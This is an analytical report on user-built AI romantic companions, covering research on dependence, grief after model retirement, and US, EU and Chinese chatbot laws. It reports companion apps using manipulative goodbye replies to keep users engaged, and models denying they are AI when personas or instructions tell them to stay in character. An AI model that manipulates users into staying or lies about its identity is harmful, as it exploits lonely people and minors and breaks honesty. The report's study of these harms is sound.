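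The study's figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a well-being app, would lower it to 31%. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions claimed that the user's departure hurt them, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion described holding the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm.

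De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether this works by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment, say goodbye, and receive a randomly chosen reply. After a polite farewell, people sent another 0.23 messages on average. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity explained much of that effect, while the more controlling replies kept people writing partly by making them angry. Enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

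The experiment shows that a single line can delay someone's exit by a minute or so, but not that such lines cause dependence. They may also drive people away, since manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app in a later experiment by the same team.

It is harder to say whether personas written by users do the same. The audit already includes some, because users write Character.AI's characters. Kieserman and colleagues found that some users make their characters jealous or obsessive, and such a character will probably object when someone leaves. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the replies to the apps' default behaviour, but they did not compare the replies with the characters' descriptions. A clingy reply could have come from the character's author, the operator's hidden instructions or the model. On Replika, the operator is a more likely source, since the researchers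 started with a fresh companion each time.

They left out general assistants such as ChatGPT. The nearest evidence on those is *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark of how models respond to users who treat them as companions. The models' replies encouraged companionship more often than they set limits, although Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely than some others to mention that it was software. Models could also encourage companionship when users say goodbye, but no study appears to have repeated the goodbye test with a partner that a user wrote on a general chatbot. Blame for a protest would depend on its source. If Ana had written that Daniel hates goodbyes, his protests would be her doing. She didn't, so any protest would have to come from the model, the operator's instructions or their earlier conversations.

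### Benefits, and which had a control group

The best evidence of benefit is for short-term relief of loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), another study led by De Freitas, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person and better than any other activity tested. Feeling heard appeared to be the main reason. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas still thinks that companions aimed at the loneliest groups, including old people and young men, would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

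Longer studies have not clearly shown this relief. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but the trial had no group that went without AI, so the season could explain the change. Kirk and colleagues did have comparison groups. Right after a conversation, their warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, but that advantage shrank over the month, and there was no lasting gain in health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on social health, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

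That last finding is a reason to be cautious about calling companions inherently addictive. But it may not apply to someone who chose a companion, wrote its persona and fell in love with it, because the trial's participants were following instructions for three weeks.

Users value support and self-understanding a great deal, but most of the evidence that companions provide them comes from studies without a control group. Agarwal and colleagues found support in 73% of the exchanges they extracted, and posts about companions that felt like a "twin" often mentioned self-discovery. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier research that credits a chatbot with easing suicidal thoughts among students, but that research relies on reports from existing users. These accounts may well be accurate, but without a comparison, nobody can tell whether a diary, a friend or an unromantic chatbot would have helped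 as much.

Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher for problematic use. Relief from loneliness may make the companion hard for them to give up. A rule that only made the companion colder would also take away some of that relief.

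### Losing a companion

A company can also hurt users by changing or ending a companion. This harm is different from dependence, because a user may grieve for a companion that never disrupted the rest of their life, just as a widow may grieve for a husband she didn't depend on.

In 2023 the operator of Replika removed the app's erotic role-play. Many users were distraught and described a profound sense of loss, according to research cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). De Freitas and colleagues describe these reactions as grief-like and interpret them as a sign of deep emotional bonds. An earlier Replika study by Laestadius and colleagues, summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors*, found intense feelings of loss when technical changes or company policies altered or ended a relationship.

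Users with companions on a general chatbot faced the same problem when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users in response to protests under the hashtag #keep4o, then retired it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Users had called the model a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and they found its successors cold. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English, including one from a Japanese user who had "cried all morning". Other comments were about uneven performance and poor reasoning, so not everyone who wanted GPT-4o back was grieving.

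*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) found posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI that resembled bereavement, from users who no longer recognised their companions after the update. One user knew of people who had moved a companion to GPT-5 but thought moving their own would be almost impossible. About 22% of the discussions about models concerned personality changes within the same version. Anyone with a companion on a company's service may therefore worry about losing it even when no update is due.

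The distress in these accounts is real, and its cause is easier to identify than the cause of loneliness, because many people reported it just after a known change. Its size and duration are unknown because the studies relied mostly on public posts, which attract people with strong feelings, and none measured users' mental health before and after the change. The word scores in Lee and colleagues' study of the same forum changed only slightly.

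Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a little controlled evidence about a planned ending. When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye to the model. Between 2% and 3.5% felt worse afterwards, except with the coldest version, where 15.8% did. A farewell seems to do little harm after a month of assigned conversations, but it may be much harder after two years of what the user regards as a marriage.

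These findings don't imply that a company should keep every model running forever. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* quotes a researcher who warns that people attached to a model may fight its retirement even when there are good reasons for it. Advance notice, a chance to say goodbye and a copy of the companion's memories would each cost less than keeping the model, but these studies did not test whether they reduce grief.

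### Who is most at risk, and does it matter who wrote the persona?

Findings differ on who is vulnerable. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people ended up more dependent if they had already used companion apps, trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend. Those with a stronger tendency to attach to others ended up lonelier. The researchers explored many traits and describe these links as leads for further work. Suh and colleagues found that age reliably predicted problematic use a year later, but loneliness, mental-health status and impulsiveness did not. With only 114 people, however, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

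Lack of other company is the most plausible risk factor. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users who had small social networks and sought emotional support from companions. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of harm in companion relationships, was sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". In such cases the companion might be deepening the isolation or might be the only thing relieving it. The trials also can't settle the question for teenagers, because Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults and the average age in Fang and colleagues' trial was about 40.

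No study appears to have tested whether user-built companions are more or less harmful than ready-made ones. General-purpose chatbots are at least the right systems to study. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' sample had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used a general-purpose model, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. But in their trial, the researchers steered the model internally, partly so that participants could not override its manner with instructions. This made the trial more precise but removed users' control over the persona, which defines a user-built companion.

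The experiment did vary one part of what users like Ana build, which is the model's memory. In half the conditions, the model could access earlier conversations. This made people see the model as slightly more of a friend, but had almost no effect on attachment or health. Participants had only a month of brief chats, so this doesn't settle what years of shared memories do.

Writing the persona could increase or reduce the harm from emotional dependence. Users might become more attached to a companion they worked to create, and they might leave out every trait that would frustrate them. But they might also be less exposed to an operator that profits from keeping them online, and better able to change a companion that was harming them. To separate these effects, researchers could have some people write a companion and give an exact copy to others who had no part in writing it. Any difference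 between the two groups would then come from having written the companion.

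## Which laws cover a companion that the user built?

In the United States, coverage depends on how each state defines a companion chatbot. California and Washington cover systems that can act as companions, which probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. Oregon's law and New York's first law cover systems designed to simulate a relationship, so they may not cover a partner that a user wrote. New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers almost any chatbot. The strictest rules in all four states protect only minors, so an adult like Ana gets little more than notices and crisis referrals.

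### Laws based on what a chatbot can do

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, whatever its maker intended.

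A general chatbot with memory seems to meet every part of the law's definition. Nearly all the people in Lee and colleagues' survey had used ChatGPT for their relationships, so it evidently can meet some people's social needs. The law excludes a bot "used only for" customer service, productivity and a few other kinds of work. Ana used her chatbot only for emails until January, but the exclusion probably wouldn't have applied even then, because the operator offers the same product to people who use it for many other things.

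A committee analysis from the California Legislature (2026) described companion chatbots as systems marketed specifically for emotional support, but the enacted definition has no such condition. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law*, a commentary for the law firm ZwillGen, that the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. On their reading, a system qualifies if it can recall a user's past interactions and meet the user's social needs "when prompted to do so", and people build partners on ChatGPT by prompting it this way. A company could still cite the committee's description as evidence that legislators meant something narrower, but courts normally start from the words of the statute.

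The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. California's definition also mentions "social needs", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) suggests that this phrase may widen it. The phrase could also narrow it, since a chatbot that can sustain a relationship without meeting any social need would fit only Washington's definition. Washington's exclusion for work tools is harder to qualify for than California's, because it doesn't apply to a tool that both sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to stir the user's emotions.

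Both states put the duties on the operator. In California that is whoever makes the platform available, and in Washington it is whoever makes the chatbot available or controls access to it. When Ana moves Daniel to a companion app, the app's operator takes on the duties, and the developer that rents out the model probably doesn't. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the word "control", which Oregon also uses, may slightly widen the category of operators. A developer can cut off an app's access to its model, but it doesn't decide who can open the app.

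Read literally, California's newer law for children, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", might cover a character's author, such as Ana once she publishes Daniel. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines an operator as a person who makes "a companion chatbot", not a platform, available to a user. The better reading excludes Ana, because a companion chatbot is an AI system and she supplied only a description. She also has no means of carrying out most of the duties, such as checking users' ages or limiting their time.

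### Laws based on design and behaviour

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), also in force from January 2027, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier conversations and preferences to personalise later conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), part of a law already in force, contains almost the same definition.

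The Future of Privacy Forum calls this approach behaviour-based because it covers a system only if the system does these things with users. But the word "designed" also makes purpose relevant, and neither state specifies whose design counts. By April, Daniel remembers Ana's shift patterns and talks to her about her sister's illness most nights. If he also asks, unprompted, how she is coping, he does all three things. The company could reply that Ana designed the boyfriend herself, using a product it had designed as an assistant.

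That reply is fairly strong, because it would be odd to make a company responsible for a design it didn't write. The reply is weaker if the company built the memory to keep people coming back and trained the model to be warm.

The condition about unprompted questions is also hard to apply when the user wrote the persona. Suppose Ana's custom instructions had told Daniel to ask about her feelings every evening. The company could then argue that she had prompted every one of those questions. On that argument, the more of the companion a user writes, the less likely these laws are to cover it. A court might avoid this result by counting only what the user typed in the conversation as a prompt, but the statutes don't settle the point.

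Oregon and New York also have different exclusions. Oregon excludes software that operates "solely" for purposes such as customer service, education or productivity, but a general chatbot has other uses too. New York excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company that sells its chatbot mainly as a work tool therefore has a better argument for exclusion in New York, even if many customers use it for romance.

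Lawyers disagree about how broadly Oregon's law applies. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it narrower than California's and Washington's. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* suggests that it could cover a health system's patient chatbot, a university's tutoring companion or a shop's support portal. Those examples fit poorly with the law's exclusions for patient care, education and customer service, so it would cover such bots only if they also did something else.

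### New York's second law

In October 2026 New York adopted a much broader definition. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses" to users, even if it doesn't simulate a relationship. The bill also covers everything that meets the main part of the 2025 definition, but replaces that law's exclusions with stricter ones. A tool for research or efficiency is excluded only if it is unable to respond on other topics, so a general chatbot can't qualify for that exclusion.

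Under this approach, a court would look at whether the operator let ChatGPT produce particular kinds of output for a user the law protects, rather than decide whether ChatGPT is a companion. That largely avoids the argument over who designed the companion.

### Intended purpose in the European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no category for companions. Many of its duties depend on a system's intended purpose, the use that its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A user who falls in love with a general assistant does not change its intended purpose. Romantic companionship is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so openly selling it does not by itself subject a company to the heaviest duties.

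Some of the Act's rules apply more widely. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers techniques with that effect as well as that aim, so a company could break it without intending to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Providers must also tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

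The Act's duties for organisations using AI do not apply to people who use it for purely personal, non-professional activities. That exempts Ana while she talks to Daniel, whether on a company's service or at home. Publishing him to several thousand strangers is harder to call purely personal, although she earns nothing from it. The service that hosts him has a much clearer role under the Act than she does.

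### How the tests apply to the four routes

The table shows whether each law would probably apply if Ana lived there, and who would have the duties.

| Law | Companion app | Published character | General chatbot | Persona file at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and Washington | Yes: the app's operator | Yes: the role-play service | Probably: the company that runs it | Probably nobody |
| Oregon | Yes, if it does all three things | Probably, on the same condition | Unclear: depends on whose design counts | Probably nobody |
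| New York, 2025 | Yes, if it does all three things | Probably, on the same condition | Probably not, if mainly designed and marketed for work | Probably nobody |
| New York, 2026 | Yes: the app's operator | Yes: the role-play service | Yes: the company that runs it | Probably nobody |
| EU AI Act | General rules only | General rules only | General rules only | Ana is exempt |

The last column follows from how the states define operators and users. Washington and New York do not count an operator as a user. If Ana is the operator of the model on her own computer, there is no separate user to whom she has duties. The developer released only the model's parameters, which are not yet a chatbot. A company that packaged the same model with a chat window and a library of girlfriends would look much more like an operator.

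### What companions may not do with minors

The newer state laws require notices and also ban some companion behaviors to protect users under 18. The operator has to enforce these bans.

| Behaviour towards a minor | Washington | Oregon | California (Adam's Law) | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as a romantic partner | Banned | Banned, possibly only if it seems human | Banned | Banned |
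| Protesting when the user leaves | Banned | Banned if unsolicited | Discouraging breaks banned | Emotional appeals banned |
| Flattery | Banned if excessive and meant to create attachment or prolong use | Affirmations meant to prolong use banned | Banned if excessive | Banned |
| Encouraging secrecy | Banned | No specific ban | Banned for hiding use | Banned |
| Remembering personal matters | No specific ban | No specific ban | Off by default | Banned after 12 hours or in a new session |
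| Long sessions | No limit | No limit | One hour, and two hours a day, by default | No limit |

The Washington State Legislature lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques". Besides those in the table, they include prompting a minor to come back for emotional support, promoting isolation from family and friends, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. The operator must take reasonable measures against all of them if it knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors.

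Oregon's ban on simulating "emotional dependence on the user" covers a chatbot that pretends to need the user, for instance by saying it can't live without them. It does not directly address a teenager who has come to need the chatbot. The ban appears in a list of statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human, so an operator could argue that a needy message is allowed as long as the chatbot is obviously software. A court might instead treat everything on the list as forbidden in itself. That reading would better explain the ban on romantic role-play between adults and minors.

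Oregon also bans companions from expressing unsolicited distress or loneliness when a minor tries to end a conversation, reduce their use or delete their account. Washington has a similar rule. Both bans address the manipulative responses to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps.

Among California's laws, Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, has the longest list of rules. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from showing romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child in a special way, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, memory and push notifications are off and time limits apply, and only a parent can change these settings. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent with a linked account, if this would not endanger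 the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

The memory rule may not require a service to erase a persona, because GovBuddy's text excludes information needed to "enable user preferences" from the definition of memory. If a 15-year-old describes a boyfriend in the custom instructions, that description could count as a preference, and the service might keep supplying it to the model. The ban on romance would still apply to the replies.

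Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's existing protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors, and that deletion is not delayed. California therefore appears set to have few chatbot duties specific to children from January to July 2027. Independent audits start even later, and until 2032 they apply only to operators with annual revenue of at least $500 million. That threshold exempts small companion apps but covers the largest companies behind general chatbots.

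### When the user asked for it

Even if the 15-year-old wrote those instructions because they wanted a boyfriend who hates goodbyes, none of the four states gives operators a general defence that the user requested the forbidden behaviour.

California's Adam's Law has no exception for romance or flattery that a user requests, and the omission seems deliberate. Legislators did include an exception for requests in the law's restriction on advertising in conversations with children, which allows recommendations that "a user explicitly requests".

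One provision of the New York State Senate's bill addresses requests more directly, banning "prompted or unprompted" outputs that the chatbot presents as personal opinions or emotional appeals. A separate ban on emotional questions applies only to unprompted ones. The remaining bans mostly don't mention prompting, and nothing in them suggests that a request would make a flirtatious reply lawful. The bill also bans output suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" who is human, is alive or has human emotions, which describes almost every romantic persona, including Daniel.

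Oregon's law leaves more room for argument because its rule on goodbyes covers only "unsolicited" messages. An operator might say that a user who wrote a clingy character had solicited clingy messages. That fits one natural meaning of the word, but it is a poor reading of a law meant to protect children, since it would let a child waive the protection by typing a sentence.

A user's request may still affect whether the operator has done enough. California, Washington and Oregon mostly require reasonable measures, so an operator that blocks ordinary requests for romance might comply even if a determined teenager occasionally gets around the block. New York makes it unlawful to provide the listed features at all, so a single failure is harder to excuse. New York also voids contract terms that shift liability under the law to users in exchange for access, so a company could not escape these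 duties by having the teenager accept responsibility for what the persona said.

The evidence on who controls a companion supports putting the legal duty on the operator even when the user builds the persona, because a teenager can ask for a jealous boyfriend but cannot set how readily the model agrees.

### What protects adults

Adults get much less protection than minors. California and Oregon require a notice that the companion is AI if a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human, and Washington requires the notice in every case. All three states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Washington also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human. California and Oregon let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

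None of these provisions stops a companion from flattering an adult, discouraging her from seeing friends or protesting when she says goodnight. If the app in Ana's case messages her as Daniel after she has been away for a day, it breaks none of the bans on manipulation, because she is 38. The trials of warm chatbots described earlier studied adults. Legislators have written the strictest rules for children, the group with the least experimental evidence, presumably because they consider children less able to look after themselves and because restricting adults' private relationships is harder to justify.

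Adults may nevertheless lose access to their companions because of the laws for minors. Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. New York exempts adults only after the operator has confirmed by an approved method that they are not minors. If Ana refuses an age check, a general chatbot in New York may not tell her that it is her partner or use what she said the previous week about her sister's illness. The practical effect of these laws on adults will therefore depend largely on age assurance.

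In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would protect adults from dependence itself. The rules cover services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. They would forbid providers from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

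A general chatbot playing Daniel could fall within the Chinese draft, because the draft's scope depends on whether a service acts like a human, not on whether it is called a "companion". The draft's ban on certain design goals fits a user-built partner less well, for the same reason that Oregon's definition does. The duty to detect dependence would apply whoever wrote the persona, but a company can only fulfil it by analysing intimate conversations. The company would also need a reliable measure of dependence, and the studies discussed earlier often did not distinguish dependence from attachment or frequent use.

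### Objections to broad laws

In 2025, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in part in a California Legislature analysis of the bill, he called the interactions that the bill targeted "abhorrent" but objected to effectively banning the technology for young people.

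User-built personas help explain the objection, because an operator can test how its chatbot usually behaves but can hardly promise that no child will ever find words that draw out a forbidden reply. Under AB 1064, the cautious choice would have been to exclude everyone under 18. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed a year later, requires reasonable measures against listed behaviours. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), although the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill.

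Critics also object that the wording is vague. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues for objective requirements that a company can test against specific product features. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Washington does not define "excessive praise", and that its ban on discouraging breaks could cover many ordinary ways of keeping people engaged. Gluck told the Associated Press that New York's second law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

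Some of this vagueness could hurt the children the laws protect. Washington bars a companion from encouraging a minor to withhold information from parents, but withholding it may be safer for a teenager whose parent is violent. Adam's Law reduces this risk by stating that its bans do not prevent a chatbot from giving age-appropriate information about abuse or neglect, but Washington's law has no equivalent clause.

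Gluck thinks that Oregon's restrictions on what a chatbot may say could raise free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. Oregon's law also lacks the clause in California's and Washington's laws that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down one part. A commentator in *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the wider regulatory effort as an attempt to "regulate loneliness".

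These objections are stronger against the lists of forbidden behaviour than against broad coverage. A law limited to products marketed as companions would miss most of the people in Kirk and colleagues' sample who had turned to AI for company or support, because few of them had used such a product. Legislators could keep the wide definition and make the bans easier to test. The ban on protesting at goodbyes is already close to testable, because a regulator could run De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test on a persona that a user had written. "Sycophancy" and "emotional appeals" would need similar tests before operators could know whether they comply.

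### How many states have laws, and what Congress has done

Counts of state chatbot laws differ because sources include different laws. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states by late August, whereas JCOTS had counted 16 states a month earlier. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states in June. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) gives 12, counting only laws enacted in 2026. Gluck and Fryc include laws on mental-health chatbots and on chatbots in general, so their total is not a count of states that regulate romantic companions.

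California and New York have each added a law since Gluck and Fryc's August list, bringing the total to at least 18 laws in the same 15 states. Only five states passed chatbot-specific laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill in 2026.

Congress has moved more slowly. By late August the House had passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes chatbot rules called the SAFE Bots Act. Senate committees had approved two other bills, Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act. Gluck and Fryc did not include Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, in their list of advancing federal bills. None of the bills they listed had passed both chambers. At the end of October Levy wrote that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI and that President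 Trump had warned the states not to regulate it themselves.

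## Do reminders that it is an AI help someone who wrote the character?

Apart from crisis referrals, the main protection for adults in state companion laws is a notice that the companion is an AI. Ana wrote Daniel, so she has known since January that he is an AI. The notice might still help her if being reminded of a known fact weakens an attachment. There is little direct evidence that this happens, and two researchers argue that reminders could hurt lonely users.

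### When the operator must give notice

California and Oregon require a notice to adults that a companion is an AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Washington State requires the notice for every user, at the start of the interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to a summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidelines by the compliance firm TrustArc, it must be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant, and circumspect person" in the circumstances. The law firm William Fry thinks the exception is narrow under the guidelines. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that people must be informed by the first interaction at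 the latest. Article 50 sets no interval for repeating the notice.

New York's 2025 law resembles Washington's. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), the operator must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, says the law also requires a statement that the companion cannot feel human emotion, but the enacted section has no such requirement.

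| Law | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled | AI notice, plus a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the companion is not human |
| Oregon | Notice if a reasonable person would believe it was human | AI notice, plus the same two reminders every three hours |
| Washington | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour |
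| New York, 2025 | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours | Same as adults |
| EU AI Act | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Same rule, with special consideration for children |

Adam's Law appears to remove California's reminders for minors, among other protections, in January 2027. Other states have mostly copied one of these patterns. MultiState reports that Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for everyone, as New York does. Idaho and Nebraska require them only for minors, and Connecticut uses Washington's two intervals.

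### What Ana would see

While Ana uses the general chatbot for Daniel, California law probably requires no notice. A reasonable person who had typed a boyfriend's description into a chatbot's settings would not think a man was writing back. Ana could argue that only the replies should count, since they describe boats and a shared past. But California's test concerns a person "interacting with a companion chatbot", and that person also sees the settings page and the product's name. The result would probably be the same under Oregon's test, if Oregon's law covers her chatbot.

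In Washington she would get a notice when she starts talking to her companion in the evening. She would rarely see a second one, because even someone who talks all evening may not go three hours without stopping. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that California's reference to "continuing" interactions leaves it unclear whether a pause of a few minutes restarts the count. Washington's phrase, "continued interaction", is unclear in the same way. An operator could avoid the question by keeping a permanent label on the screen, if the label is conspicuous enough.

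New York's 2025 law probably applies to Daniel only once Ana moves him to the companion app, where she could expect a one-line reminder once a day that he is an AI. In the EU, a provider could argue that no notice is needed because anyone who has set up a character obviously knows it is an AI. But a label costs almost nothing, so the provider has little reason to rely on that argument. If Ana runs Daniel on her own computer, no operator owes her a notice.

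The strangers who meet the published Daniel did not write him, so although they know they are on a role-play service, they have less reason than Ana to think about what produces the replies. In January 2026 Character.AI showed the words "This is A.I." in its chat window. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) observed in *Disclosure By Design* that the text was small and suggested that this might be deliberate, to preserve immersion while technically meeting the rules. Such a small notice may not satisfy a law that requires a "clear and conspicuous" one.

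### When the instructions say to stay in character

Besides the notice, Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, whether or not the user asks, and from producing any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. This rule protects adults as well as minors, while Oregon's nearest equivalents apply only to minors. Oregon's rules cover explicit claims to be "sentient or human" and any "material misrepresentation" about the companion's identity, capabilities or training data.

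Suppose Ana adds a line to Daniel's persona telling him to stay in character whatever she asks. When she later asks whether he is real, he says yes. She requested that answer and isn't deceived by it, but Washington's rule has no exception for users who ask for a fiction. The operator would have to override her instruction with its own. It could still comply if Daniel occasionally claimed to be real, since the rule requires only reasonable measures.

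It's less clear what happens when Daniel mentions that he spent the morning varnishing a hull. A court would probably ask whether the remark, in context, denied that he is an AI. On a literal reading, the remark conflicts with the notice because software can't varnish anything, but that reading would forbid nearly every romantic persona with a body or a job. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the statute, which bans mimicking a romantic partner only for minors.

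Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, draw a more precise line between identity, a fact about the system, and role, something the system can perform. "Are you a human?" is a question about identity and should always get a truthful answer. "Are you my girlfriend?" is a question about role, and a chatbot can say yes without denying that it is an AI. They would require disclosure only when the user asks directly, so that people who want an immersive story can decide when to step out of it. Washington's rule is stricter because it also covers claims the chatbot makes unprompted.

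### Do models admit it?

Gausen and colleagues asked six models 20 versions of the identity question under 35 different sets of instructions, repeating each combination ten times. With ordinary assistant instructions, most of the models said they were AI nearly every time. Adding a single sentence that gave the model a name, sex and age cut the disclosure rate to under 50% for most of them. Telling the model not to break character lowered the rate again, and longer character descriptions could also suppress disclosure. When the instructions forbade the model to say it was AI, every model's disclosure rate in text fell below 1.5%.

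For the institute's larger benchmark, *RealityTest* (2026), researchers collected 3,152 questions from 784 participants in 49 countries. They put the most direct ones to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's agent or an AI companion. In text, the rate at which models disclosed being AI ranged from 8% to 92%. GPT-4o, the model whose retirement caused so much grief, disclosed it 13% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.1. The wording of the question explained more of the variation (26% in text) than the choice of model did (18%).

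The researchers then tested the best performers under harder conditions. An instruction to "always stay in character" lowered the disclosure rate, and an instruction never to admit to being AI cut it to between 3% and 27%. Adding up to 20 earlier turns of conversation raised or lowered the rate, depending on the subject. Nobody can therefore predict from these tests what Daniel would say after months of evening conversations.

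Both studies put the persona in the system prompt, which the operator normally writes. Ana's custom instructions may carry less weight on a service that ranks its own rules above the user's, so her Daniel might admit to being an AI more readily than the test characters did. The companies have also released newer models since then. The results are still a problem for operators in Washington. The simplest measure is a hidden line telling the model to disclose that it is an AI when asked. Gausen and colleagues tried that, but disclosure stayed below 25% when other instructions contradicted it. They suggest training models to be honest about their identity, or adding a filter that detects the question and checks the answer. An operator that rents its model can add the filter but usually can't retrain the model.

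A model can disclose that it is an AI without ending the role-play. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), an audit of models playing human experts, counts a reply as disclosure even if the model says it is an AI and then continues in the character's voice. A companion character like Daniel could likewise say that he is an AI and keep teasing the user about her shift patterns.

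### What reminders do to attachment

When a model is asked whether it is an AI, an honest answer matters most to people who are unsure. The available experiments only indirectly test whether reminders change anything for people who already know.

*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) generated 2,240 conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot that showed one of 16 behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a relationship. A group of 628 Americans rated the conversations, and then a second group of 3,646 people in the US, UK, India and Nigeria did the same. Both groups found chatbots that behaved like companions less likable and had less trust in their competence and reliability (cognitive trust).

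But the raters were reading transcripts of other people's conversations, and people who have fallen in love with a chatbot respond differently to such behaviour. Although the study is good evidence of how a stranger judges a companion, it is poor evidence of how Ana would react to a notice while arguing with Daniel. Anthis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which standard disclaimers often had limited effect in real use.

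People also stop noticing labels they see every day. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that shows risk warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude. Its findings support showing fewer redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear. The study was too short to show whether people keep reading the warnings once the novelty wears off. Because the warnings concerned the risks of particular replies, a fixed line saying "this is an AI" would presumably lose people's attention sooner.

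A reminder might weaken a companion's effects on a user's other relationships if it made the companion seem less humanlike. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the three-week trial with word games mentioned earlier, found that participants who saw the companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. However, the trial did not test a reminder, and people who wanted more social connection were also more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike.

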